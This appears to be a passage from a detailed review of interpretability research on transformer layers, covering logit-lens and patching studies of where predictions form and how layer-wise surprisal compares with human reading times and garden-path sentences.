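| Detokenization | Combine word fragments and nearby words into units | Early attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up meaning from context | A probe for word meaning is most accurate in the middle layers |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
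| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common |

They also removed single layers from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and in other runs swapped two neighbouring layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-1 accuracy. That range can't include removing the first layer, which ruined every model's output. In some models, swapping the last two layers did similar damage.

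In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than removing one. If the layers add F_a and F_b, the normal order and the swapped order give

h + F_a(h) + F_b(h + F_a(h))

h + F_b(h) + F_a(h + F_b(h))

The two results are similar if neither layer's output depends much on the other's, so neighbouring middle layers seem to work largely independently. This is good evidence that the two ends of the network differ from the middle, but it doesn't show a boundary between the second and third stages. Lad and colleagues place that boundary around the midpoint based on their probes, neuron counts and logit-lens readouts.

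For the first stage, they looked for attention heads that join the pieces of a word. One head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B attends mostly to the first token of a long word, such as "refurbishments", when processing the word's last token. It doesn't do this in random sequences that contain no such word.

The probe for the second stage was trained to classify whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The probe's accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where the entropy of the logit lens was still high. Lad and colleagues conclude that the model has built up meaning by then but isn't yet using it to predict the next token. Only the logit lens supports the second part of that conclusion, and it probably makes the second stage look further from a final prediction than it is, since trained decoders recover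 more of the final prediction from early and middle layers.

In the third stage, the readouts move towards the final output while neurons that promote particular tokens become more common, peaking at about 85% of the model's depth. These two observations aren't fully independent, because Lad and colleagues classify a neuron by multiplying its output weights by W_U, the same matrix the lens uses.

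The evidence for sharpening includes an intervention by Lad and colleagues, who ran a block of five layers from the second half of a model twice and found that the entropy of the model's actual output fell. Late layers can therefore make a prediction more confident, but they don't always. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, which uses prompts about family relations, the entropy of the readouts fell and then rose in the final layers of almost every model. In one model, Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy on the longest stories reached about 50% at an intermediate layer but was only 10% at the final layer, where the top token was often a blank to fill in. The researchers suspect that part of this drop came from prompting the model without the chat format used in its training.

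Lad and colleagues add that the boundaries between stages are approximate, that several stages can overlap in one layer, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

### What the second half of the layers does

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether later layers build on the results of earlier ones. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten school maths problems. The main one had three steps:

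1. Run the model and record F_l, the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream.
2. Run it again without one layer, and record the new additions F'_l.
3. For every later layer, compute the relative change ‖F_l − F'_l‖ / ‖F_l‖.

Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers added. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, although it changed the model's output about as much. The layers in the second half therefore affect the prediction, but they mostly don't use one another's results.

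In a second version, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only at positions up to a chosen one and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network hardly affected those later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. The information that later tokens get from earlier ones, such as facts about the Colosseum, seems to come mostly from the first half.

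Logit lens results change at about the same depth, where the lens's KL divergence from the final output starts to fall and its five highest-ranked tokens start to match the model's. Because the skipping experiments used no lens, this agreement is good evidence that the second half of the model mainly refines the current prediction. The tests covered a narrow range of texts, though Csordás and colleagues repeated the main ones on other Llama and Qwen models.

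Csordás and colleagues also asked whether deeper models perform new kinds of computation. For every pair of layers, they fitted a linear map from the states of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to those of the 14-billion-parameter version. The maps fit best between layers at the same relative depth. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. But the part of the larger model's states that the maps fail to predict could still include computation that the smaller model can't do.

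### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model solves a problem step by step within one pass, later steps have to happen in later layers, so harder problems should use more depth. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a "depth score", an average layer number weighted by importance:

d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

where e_l is the effect that skipping layer l has on later positions. In a four-layer model with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10 = 2. If all four layers mattered equally, it would be 2.5. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of steps in factual questions, although the test used only 20 examples at each level.

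*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found that Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters underuse their depth. It compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. The share of their depth that models used did not differ systematically with model size or task difficulty. The paper combined logit-lens readouts with the similarity between each layer's addition and the residual stream, and it calls for better-validated measures.

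*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* argues that these studies defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens. It uses stories that link 2 to 10 family relations and stop just before a one-word answer. In one story with two relations, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, so the correct answer for Elizabeth's relation to Michael is "daughter".

The researchers generated 100 stories of each length and tested models with up to 14 billion parameters. The logit lens began to show family words with high probability about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most of the smaller models, accuracy started to rise at the same layer for short and long stories. In some larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it rose several layers earlier for short stories.

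This finding comes from only one lens. The models were also more accurate on the short stories, and a curve that ends higher can seem to start rising earlier.

The researchers therefore used patching as well. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", so that the model's answer changed. They then copied a single state from the original run into the changed one. If copying the state at the altered word restores the original answer, later positions haven't yet received the necessary information from that word. The information has already reached the last position if copying the state there restores the answer.

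In longer stories, other positions picked up the information from the altered word in earlier layers. The information also reached the last position earlier in stories mainly about brothers and sisters, but not in a second set with more varied relations. The first effect is therefore stronger evidence that pretrained models adjust how they use their depth. Each comparison used at most 30 stories.

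Training on the task made the adjustment clearer. The researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia models either by changing all the weights or by adding small trainable matrices to the attention parts only. When they changed all the weights, the right answers to longer stories became readable in later layers, but the models failed on stories longer than those in training and lost their general language ability. The attention-only models kept that ability and could handle the longer stories.

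For the attention-only models, the two methods gave different results. The logit lens showed answers appearing at about the same depth for every story length, while patching showed that information moved between positions over a wider range of layers in longer stories. A lens applied at the last position can't detect extra computation at earlier positions.

Csordás and colleagues also found that small models trained from scratch on maths used more layers for later steps. Models can evidently learn to use depth this way, but ordinary pretraining seems to promote it only weakly.

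### When a multiple-choice answer becomes fixed

Multiple-choice questions make it easy to follow a decision, because the readout only has to rank a few letters. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, gave four models 100 questions from each of four datasets and ranked the answer letters at every layer with the logit lens. They define the "hard decision layer" as the one where the average rank of the model's eventual choice improves most. These are the results for QASC, a set of science questions:

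| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy from that layer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B | 25 of 36 | 31% | 70% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 18 of 32 | 28% | 59% | 74% |
| Mistral, 7B | 20 of 32 | 38% | 56% | 62% |
| Granite 3.3, 2B | 32 of 40 | 27% | 51% | 67% |

Some layer will always show the largest improvement, unless the ranks never improve, so the size and consistency of the improvement are what matter. In Qwen, the largest improvement came at layer 25 on all four datasets, with three, four or five options, and before and after fine-tuning. At that layer, the model's eventual choice had an average rank between 1.01 and 1.09. If different questions had switched at different layers, the average would have changed gradually, so most of them must have switched at the same layer.

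The term "hard decision" fits the other models less well. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style dataset, Llama's eventual choice had an average rank of 1.97 at layer 18, so the model often changed its ranking later. On the graduate-level SuperGPQA dataset, the decision layer moved to 23 for Llama and 33 for Granite.

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that the layers after this point could be removed with little loss on multiple-choice tasks, though their table shows a drop of 15 percentage points for Llama. They acknowledge that the final layers matter when the format changes. With Roman numerals as labels, Qwen's accuracy was 57% when read from layer 25 but 77% at the final layer. They also suggest that larger models decide earlier, but they tested only four models, all from different families.

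Even Qwen's sudden change at layer 25 doesn't show when the model selects an answer. The model may identify the right option earlier and convert it into a letter at that layer. Or the choice may already exist but not be in a format that W_U can decode until layer 25, which would also explain why the layer is the same for every dataset. The study used no trained decoder or intervention that could distinguish these possibilities.

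Gupta and colleagues' transplants from a sentiment task are causal evidence for a change partway through the network, though they concern the kind of answer and not the choice between A and B.

### Character counting and late suppression

A model can also contain the right answer and still give a wrong one. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models how many times a letter occurs in a word. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would be right a third of the time, and the models did little better. Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

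Datta and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the count, using different words for training and testing. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate in most layers of every model. They examined only Qwen2.5-3B at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to answer, and accuracy there stayed below 80%. Some of the information had apparently not reached that position.

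They then used the logit lens to measure the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the correct one. The gap widened most in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last feed-forward network added about 4 percentage points on average, the last layer's attention 9, and its feed-forward network 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, almost all of the widening came from the last feed-forward network, which added about 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues conclude that these components suppress the right answer in favour of a simpler habit, such as always answering 1.

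This measurement can't establish that the model suppresses the right answer. It covers only about 100 questions, and because the model got all of them wrong, the gap between the wrong digit's probability and the right digit's had to end up positive. Suppose an early readout gives "1" and "2" a probability of 0.001 each, and the final output gives them 0.6 and 0.3. If the right answer is 2, its probability has risen 300-fold, yet the gap has grown from 0 to 0.3. A fairer test would track the right digit's own logit and compare questions the model got right with those it got wrong.

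Patching gives modest support. Copying in the output of one attention head from a run with the right count made Qwen's answer worse by about 10% to 15% on the paper's scale. The paper describes this head as part of the final layer but labels it layer 32, and the model has 36 layers. No head had a strong, consistent role in carrying the count to the end of the prompt.

The probe results are better supported than the explanation for the errors. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* also found that the hidden states contained counts that the output step failed to express. In both studies, the model may never turn the count into a strong preference for the right digit, in which case the late layers have no right answer to suppress. The same faults appeared in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and in chat versions, but the study didn't test larger models or allow written reasoning.

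### English words in the middle of Llama-2

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) investigated whether models trained mostly on English use English internally when they work in other languages. They tested Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, whose training data was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese.

In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word such as "fleur" (flower). In another, the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. Every answer was a single Chinese token with a single-token English equivalent, so the logit lens could track the probability of both.

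Neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's, and rose steeply in the last five layers. The pattern was similar for all three model sizes and for answers in German, French and Russian.

The simplest interpretation is that Llama-2 translates into English, works out the answer and translates it back. Wendler and colleagues prefer the explanation that the middle layers represent a concept largely independent of language. Because of the training data, that concept's vector lies closer to "flower" than to its Chinese equivalent, so W_U ranks the English word first.

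Their main evidence is token energy, which measures how closely a state aligns with the rows of W_U, relative to how closely those rows align with one another. In the 80-layer model, token energy was about 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as Chinese replaced English in the lens's output. While the lens assigned high probability to English words, most of the state lay in directions that have little effect on the readout. The states therefore contain much more than an English word, but low token energy doesn't show that the rest is a language-independent concept.

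Two earlier results fit the concept explanation. Panickssery found non-English words for "city" in Llama-2 for an English prompt, and Qwen's J-lens readouts for puns and poetry included Chinese tokens. Neither result would be likely if middle layers simply translated everything into English.

The model's vocabulary also seems to matter. When the task was only to repeat a word, the probability of the Chinese word rose as early as that of its English equivalent, but in the other languages the English word's probability still rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French ones, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is weaker when a language has its own tokens for whole words.

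A tuned lens can't easily check the finding, because it would be trained to turn a state that resembles "flower" into the Chinese answer, which is what the model finally predicts. Interventions could help more, but replacing "flower" with "tree" in the middle layers wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict that the Chinese answer would change. A better test would use English words with two meanings. If Llama-2 passed through the word "bank" alone, it might sometimes translate a French word for a financial bank into the Chinese word for a riverbank. The prominence of English in the readouts is well established for Llama-2, and an initial test on Mistral-7B gave the same pattern, but it is much less certain that the model uses English words to reach its answer.

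### Measuring where a prediction settles

"The layer where the answer forms" can mean several things. Suppose a 12-layer model gives the following readouts for "Rome" in the Colosseum example, and the word's rank stays near 900 before layer 4:

| Layer | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 900 | 40 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

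Six reasonable rules give six different answers:

| Rule | Layer |
|---|---|
| Largest improvement in rank | 5 |
| First in the top ten | 6 |
| First ranks top | 7 |
| Ranks top from here to the end | 9 |
| First has a probability above one half | 11 |
| Rank stays the same for five layers | None, so perhaps recorded as 12 |

Some studies use the distance between two of these points. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) measured the gap between the layer where the right answer first ranked top and the layer where it became final. The task was to answer a question from several documents, only one of which contained the answer. The gap was widest when that document was in the middle, where models also answered least accurately. The answer first ranked top at similar depths wherever the document was, so looking only at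 that layer would have missed most of this effect.

The last rule in the table comes from *LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project on 2,500 sentences. Rathi tracked the rank of the actual next word and called the first layer where that rank became stable the word's saturation layer. In Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, the average saturation layer was 21.9 for conjunctions and 27.9 for proper nouns. Rathi interprets this as a sign that words carrying meaning need more processing than grammatical words.

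The rule itself could produce much of that difference. Rathi assigns the last layer to any word whose rank never stabilises. If the five layers start at the saturation layer, the rule can detect saturation no later than layer 24, so an average of 27.9 means that more than 95% of proper nouns never met the rule. A word also keeps its exact rank more easily at the top than at rank 4,000, where tiny changes in the logits reorder many tokens, so words that the model predicts well will seem to settle earlier. Verbs did not reach first place at any layer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 32.6% for determiners such as "the".

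Rathi also simulated stopping at the saturation layer. The prediction matched the model's final one 95.7% of the time, but that figure includes many words for which the simulation skipped no layers. For conjunctions, stopping at their average saturation layer saved 21.2% of the computation but changed the prediction in 15.4% of cases.

*LayerLens* reports that the shape of a trajectory identifies correct predictions better than the model's final confidence does, with a ranking score of 0.815 compared with 0.778. However, the trajectory follows the real next word, so its score uses the answer it is supposed to help judge. The trajectory can't be computed for new text until that word is known, and the comparison is weak evidence about whether predictions that settle late are less reliable.

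The choice of decoder can change the measured depth as much as the rule for deciding when a prediction has formed. In one Gemma model, "Paris" became the top prediction six layers earlier with the J-lens than with the logit lens. Billa's trained network could complete sequences 18 layers earlier, though it may perform some of the later layers' computation itself.

Using the same rule and decoder for two groups of texts removes only some of these problems. Suppose the probability of the right answer rises steadily over the same ten layers, to 0.9 in easy questions and 0.6 in hard ones. It passes 0.5 at the sixth of these layers in the easy questions and the ninth in the hard ones, although both rises start and end together. Dividing each curve by its final value would remove this difference, and patching could then test whether the hard questions really use more layers.

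## Layer readouts compared with human reading, word by word

The studies described so far compare a model's layers with its own final output or with a known answer. The layers can also be compared with human readers, who also read a sentence one word at a time and spend longer on some words than on others. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) describes a common method, self-paced reading. Dashes hide the whole sentence at first, and each key press uncovers the next word and hides the previous one. Before uncovering "mat" in "The cat sat on the mat", a reader has seen exactly the words that the model uses to predict it.

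According to surprisal theory, the effort of processing a word rises in proportion to its surprisal. Testing this requires estimates of how strongly readers expect each word. Researchers can ask people to guess the next word, but this doesn't work for unlikely words. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, point out that on a logarithmic scale, the step in probability from 0.0001 to 0.0099 is as large as the step from 0.01 to 0.99. No realistic number of volunteers would be enough to measure the smaller pair, so researchers use language models instead.

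Surprisal predicts human reading times well on ordinary text, but surprisal from larger models often fits them worse, even though those models predict text better. These results used only the last layer, so an earlier layer might fit better.

### Layer surprisal

The layer surprisal of a word is its surprisal under the readout at layer l:

s_l(w_t) = −log p_l(w_t | w_1, …, w_(t−1))

If the readout at layer 4 gives "mat" a probability of 1/64 and the final layer gives it 1/4, the word's surprisal is 6 bits at layer 4 and 2 bits at the final layer.

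Long and rare words take longer to read whatever the context, and a difficult word often slows reading of the next word or two (spillover). To account for both effects, researchers fit two regressions to the reading times. The first uses the length and frequency of the current word and the two before it, plus the surprisal of those two earlier words. The second adds the current word's surprisal. The increase in log-likelihood measures how much the current word's surprisal helps explain the reading times. Repeating this with each layer's surprisal values gives a curve across depth.

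### Fast measures and early layers

Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, applied this method to GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with 14 million to 66 billion parameters. They used the logit lens for all the models and the tuned lens where a trained one was available. The human data came from four kinds of measurement:

- Self-paced reading times.
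- First-pass gaze duration, the time a reader's eyes stay on a word before first leaving it.
- The Maze task, in which people choose which of two words continues the sentence.
- The N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

The last layer often fitted self-paced reading times and gaze durations worse than earlier layers of the same model did. The table gives the average increase in log-likelihood, multiplied by 1,000, for the logit lens on two sets of texts. Only figures in the same row are comparable.

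| Texts and measure | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |
| UCL sentences, gaze duration | 22.6 | 25.1 | 5.0 |
| UCL sentences, N400 | 57.5 | 14.0 | 32.3 |

The two Natural Stories rows use the same texts, so a difference in texts can't explain why early layers fit one measure and late layers fit the other. Across all the data, early layers tended to fit the faster measures, and late layers tended to fit the Maze task and the N400. The last row is an exception with the logit lens, but with the tuned lens the last fifth of the layers fitted best there too.

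Including the inner layers also changed the result for model size. When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer, larger models generally fit the reading data as well as smaller ones or better, except on the Maze data from Natural Stories. In a further test on gaze durations in 13 languages, the last layer was rarely the best, but the best layers were deeper than in the English tests. Larger models still fit worse in several languages.

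Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that early layers resemble readers with limited working memory. Surprisal from early layers was closer to that of a bigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous one, while surprisal from later layers was closer to that of a large model that uses the whole context. The researchers argue that choosing a word in the Maze task makes people use more of the context than ordinary reading does.

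#### Choosing a layer after seeing the data

Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, note that this study picked the best layer separately for each dataset and measure, and measured fit on the data used to fit the regression. The best of 64 noisy scores will usually beat the best of 12, so picking the best layer gives deeper models an advantage, and deeper models are usually larger. This weakens the result on model size more than the result on inner layers. In several of the larger models, around 80% of the inner layers beat the best last-layer score in their model family on gaze and self-paced reading data. Luck in choosing one layer can't explain that.

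In *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, Hayakawa and Saggion (2026) ran a fairer test on people reading English as a second language. They chose the layer using 11 texts and predicted gaze durations on a twelfth, then repeated this with each text held out in turn. The chosen layer had a smaller error than the last layer in 21 of 24 comparisons, but the differences were tiny. In the most favourable case, the average error in log gaze duration was 0.0896 with only word length and frequency, 0.0889 with the last layer's surprisal added, and 0.0867 with the chosen layer's surprisal added instead.

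In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) instead found that logit-lens surprisal from the last few layers generally predicted reading times best. They also tested on held-out data, using the multilingual model mGPT and two smaller models. They attribute the difference to the size of their models, since Kuribayashi and colleagues had found the advantage of early layers mainly in larger ones. But mGPT has 1.3 billion parameters, and in two English models of about that size, GPT-2 XL and OPT-1.3B, most inner layers had predicted gaze durations better than the last layer. The advantage of early layers therefore seems to depend on more than size, perhaps on the training languages or the texts.

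#### Words with several tokens

Adding up the surprisals of a word's tokens can create an apparent advantage for early layers. Suppose an early readout is so uninformative that it gives nearly every token a surprisal of 15 bits. A word with one token gets 15 bits and a word with three tokens gets 45, however predictable either word is. The layer's surprisal would mostly reflect the number of tokens in the word, and words with more tokens tend to be the long, rare ones that people read slowly.

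Kuribayashi and colleagues controlled for word frequency and length in letters, but not for the number of tokens. The early layers' advantage over the last layer was largest for long and infrequent words, as expected under this explanation. Their own explanation is that large models predict rare words better than people can, and so underestimate how surprising those words are to readers. Repeating the analysis on single-token words would help to distinguish the two explanations.

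### Differences between readers

Hayakawa and Saggion mainly wanted to know whether the best-fitting layers depend on the reader. They compared the top and bottom quarters of 1,001 people ranked by vocabulary test score, and applied the logit lens to 12 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each group, they calculated "Predictive Depth" by averaging the layers' positions, weighting each layer by how much its surprisal improved the regression, and expressing the result as a fraction of the model's depth.

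For first-pass gaze duration, Predictive Depth was greater for readers with smaller vocabularies in 10 of the 12 models, possibly because people who recognise words less easily rely on context sooner. For total gaze duration, which includes later returns to a word, this held in only 4 models. Predictive Depth was greater for total than for first-pass gaze duration in all 12 models for readers with larger vocabularies and in 10 for those with smaller ones, which supports the link between slower measures and later layers.

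The difference between the groups is small, averaging 0.024, or about two layers in an 80-layer model. Two Gemma models account for most of it, and without them the average is about 0.01, or less than one layer. The 12 results also aren't independent, because every model was compared with the same readers and texts.

### Predicting reading times from whole hidden states

Layer surprisal reduces a readout to one number. Tsipidi and colleagues instead fit a regression on all 2,048 coordinates of mGPT's hidden state at each layer, penalizing large weights to limit overfitting. The table shows how much each predictor reduced the squared error on held-out English text from the Provo corpus, compared with a baseline of standard word properties.

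| Measure | Final-layer surprisal | Best layer's hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation (the first time the eyes stop on the word) | 2.3 | 17.9 |
| Gaze duration | 40.0 | 57.2 |
| Total reading time | 290.6 | 198.1 |

The second of the 24 layers was best for all three measures. Tsipidi and colleagues suggest that early layers retain information about a word's form and grammar that matters when the eyes first reach it. The pattern varied across corpora and languages. On a second English corpus, hidden states also did better than surprisal for total reading time. In Greek, surprisal did better for gaze duration and total reading time. In Turkish, even the best layer's states did slightly worse than the baseline for first fixation and gaze duration.

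The comparison somewhat favors the hidden states. Surprisal comes from the prediction made before the word, but the hidden states come from the word's own position, so they also encode which word it is. A regression on early states can therefore learn that particular words, or kinds of words, take longer to read, without using any prediction. The table also reports the best of 24 layers for the hidden states but only one value for surprisal.

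To check for chance associations, Tsipidi and colleagues refitted the regressions to shuffled reading times, which generally gave larger errors. They didn't test untrained models, and in earlier work cited by Riccio and Maturo, untrained networks of the same size achieved much of the fit obtained with such vectors from trained networks. So the results show that early states contain information related to reading times, but not that the model learned anything about how people read.

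### Resolution depth

Two words can have the same final surprisal but reach it at different layers. Riccio and Maturo tested whether this difference helps to predict reading times. Their measure, resolution depth, is the average position of the changes in a word's surprisal:

D(w) = Σ v_i |s_i(w) − s_(i−1)(w)| / Σ |s_i(w) − s_(i−1)(w)|

where v_i is the midpoint between layers i−1 and i, on a scale from 0 at the embedding to 1 at the last layer. Here are two invented words in a four-layer model:

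| | Embedding | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of word A | 12 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.19 |
| Surprisal of word B | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 4 | 0.81 |

For word A, the changes of 6 and 2 have midpoints of 0.125 and 0.375, so D = (6 × 0.125 + 2 × 0.375)/8 = 0.19. Final-layer surprisal is 4 for both words, so it doesn't distinguish them.

Riccio and Maturo applied tuned lenses to ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models and used eight English reading corpora with 81,957 words. Their regression already included each word's length, frequency, number of tokens and bigram surprisal, the model's final surprisal and entropy, the total change across layers, and the surprisal from the best single layer. They chose that layer using only the training data and measured all gains on held-out text.

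Words with a higher resolution depth took longer to read, and so did the words after them. Adding resolution depth raised the log-likelihood by 0.26 millinats per word (thousandths of a nat, the unit for natural logarithms), about 2% of the gain from final-layer surprisal. For GPT-2 on the corpus with the clearest effect, an increase of one standard deviation in resolution depth went with 0.6% to 1.3% more time on the word and 1.1% to 1.6% more on the next one.

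The controls are better than those in most of this literature. The gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the layers, and there was no gain in untrained networks, which they could read only with the logit lens. A gain of 0.17 millinats remained when they used only single-token words, so the token-counting problem doesn't explain the effect.

The effect is less certain across texts. GPT-2's gain came almost entirely from one corpus and Pythia's from another. If the eight corpora are treated as a sample of all possible ones, the estimated average gain is only 0.07 millinats, not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is partly because extra regression terms reduce held-out accuracy in small corpora even when they are harmless in large ones. Compared with shuffled layers, which carry the same penalty, the average gain was 0.23 millinats and was positive in seven of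 the eight corpora.

Some of the information may also concern the general level of surprisal more than its timing. A word's average surprisal over all layers, which doesn't depend on the order of the layers, gave a gain of 0.14 by itself. The further gain of 0.10 from adding resolution depth was just short of statistical significance.

Rules that pick a single settling point, such as the first layer from which the top token stays the same, did not help. Among words with similar final surprisal, those that settled late tended to be shorter, more frequent, and function words such as "and" or "in". Rathi found that function words settled early but did not compare words of equal surprisal, so the two results don't conflict.

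### A garden-path sentence in a layer-by-word grid

Garden-path sentences, which mislead readers about their structure, are rare in ordinary text. The standard example is "The horse raced past the barn fell". Most readers take "raced" as the main verb, so "fell" doesn't seem to fit. The sentence means the same as "The horse that was raced past the barn fell", which serves as the control. Readers slow down much more at "fell" and just after it in the garden-path sentence than in the control.

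The table shows how the grid column at "barn", where the model predicts the next word, might look for the two sentences in a 12-layer model. The numbers and words are invented.

| Layer | Garden path: top guess | Surprisal of "fell" | Control: top guess | Surprisal of "fell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | door | 15 bits | door | 15 bits |
| 6 | and | 14 bits | and | 13 bits |
| 9 | full stop | 14 bits | was | 9 bits |
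| 12 | full stop | 13 bits | was | 7 bits |

In this example, the words "that was" begin to have a large effect between layers 6 and 9, where the control readout starts to predict a verb. The final surprisals would show the six-bit difference but not at which layers it arose. The next column, at "fell", would show whether the model now predicts the end of the sentence or still treats "raced" as the main verb. A real study would need many such pairs, and patching to confirm where the difference arises.

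In self-paced reading, the reader can see from the remaining dashes that at least one more word follows "barn". The model doesn't have this information, so it can assign much of its probability to a full stop, which the reader has already ruled out.

#### Findings on difficult sentences

Yoshida and colleagues cite evidence that final-layer surprisal predicts only about a tenth to a thirtieth of the slowdown in garden-path sentences. It also fails to rank the types of garden path correctly. Zhou and colleagues list three types, from hardest to easiest for readers:

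- "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", which has the same structure as the horse sentence.
- "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm", where "the lamb" first looks like the object of "attacked".
- "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm", where "the lamb" first looks like the object of "found".

Hidden states may contain signs of ambiguity that the output doesn't show. In *Garden Path Traversal in GPT-2*, Jurayj and Rudman (2022) compared hidden states directly, using distances and cosine similarities rather than a decoder. They found periods of ambiguity that surprisal routinely missed, where the sentence could have led to a garden path but didn't.

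According to Hayakawa and Saggion, a 2026 follow-up by Kuribayashi and other colleagues found that early layers fit human reading better on natural text, but deeper layers fit it better on syntactically difficult passages. Riccio and Maturo add that the change in the prediction between the first and last layers helped to explain reading times for garden-path sentences. This difference would make sense if readers need more of the context to recover from a misreading than to read an easy sentence.

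Zhou and colleagues measure how much each new word changes a parser's probabilities for possible sentence structures. They trained the parser with upcoming words masked, much as the dashes hide them from a reader. "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" have the same structure, so the last word causes a similar update in both, although "table" is much more surprising. At "fell", however, the preferred structure has to change. Their measure fitted garden-path reading times better than surprisal did. A lens that outputs only tokens can't distinguish an unexpected word from an unexpected structure at any layer.

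### Why a good fit need not mean a shared mechanism

Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned three GPT-2 models so that a regression on final-layer surprisal would match human reading times for garden-path sentences. The models then captured the slowdown in new sentences with different ambiguous verbs, fitted ordinary reading times better than before, and kept their general language ability. The failure of standard models may therefore come from their probabilities rather than from surprisal theory. But if either choosing another layer or retraining the model can improve the fit, a better fit at layer 10 is weak evidence that readers do anything like the computation in layers 1 to 10.

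A simpler explanation for the link between early layers and fast measures is that early layers use less context, and gaze durations may reflect less context than the Maze task does. If so, a separate model limited to a few preceding words might fit gaze durations just as well, without any sequence of steps that resembles reading. Hayakawa and Saggion also warn against matching layers to stages of human cognition.

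Studies of decisions give some independent support for a closer parallel. *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025) found that measures of how a prediction develops across layers improved estimates of people's accuracy and response times, beyond what the final layer could explain. One task was to name capitals where a larger city is a tempting wrong answer, such as Chicago for Illinois. A 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model tended to favour the larger city in its middle layers and the capital in later ones. This human-like shift depends on the model, since the smallest model tested favoured the wrong city throughout and the largest favoured the capital throughout.

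Riccio and Maturo offer two explanations for their result. Readers' expectations may differ from the readout at every layer, in which case the trajectory gives a better estimate of them. Or a word may take longer to read because predicting it requires more computation. Timing is a problem for the second explanation, because the model finishes its prediction of "mat" at "the", before "mat" appears. If people predict words the same way, a slow prediction might delay them on "the", but the study's main test looked for delays only on the predicted word and the one after it. Riccio and Maturo suggest experiments that vary how much computation a prediction needs while keeping the word's probability fixed.
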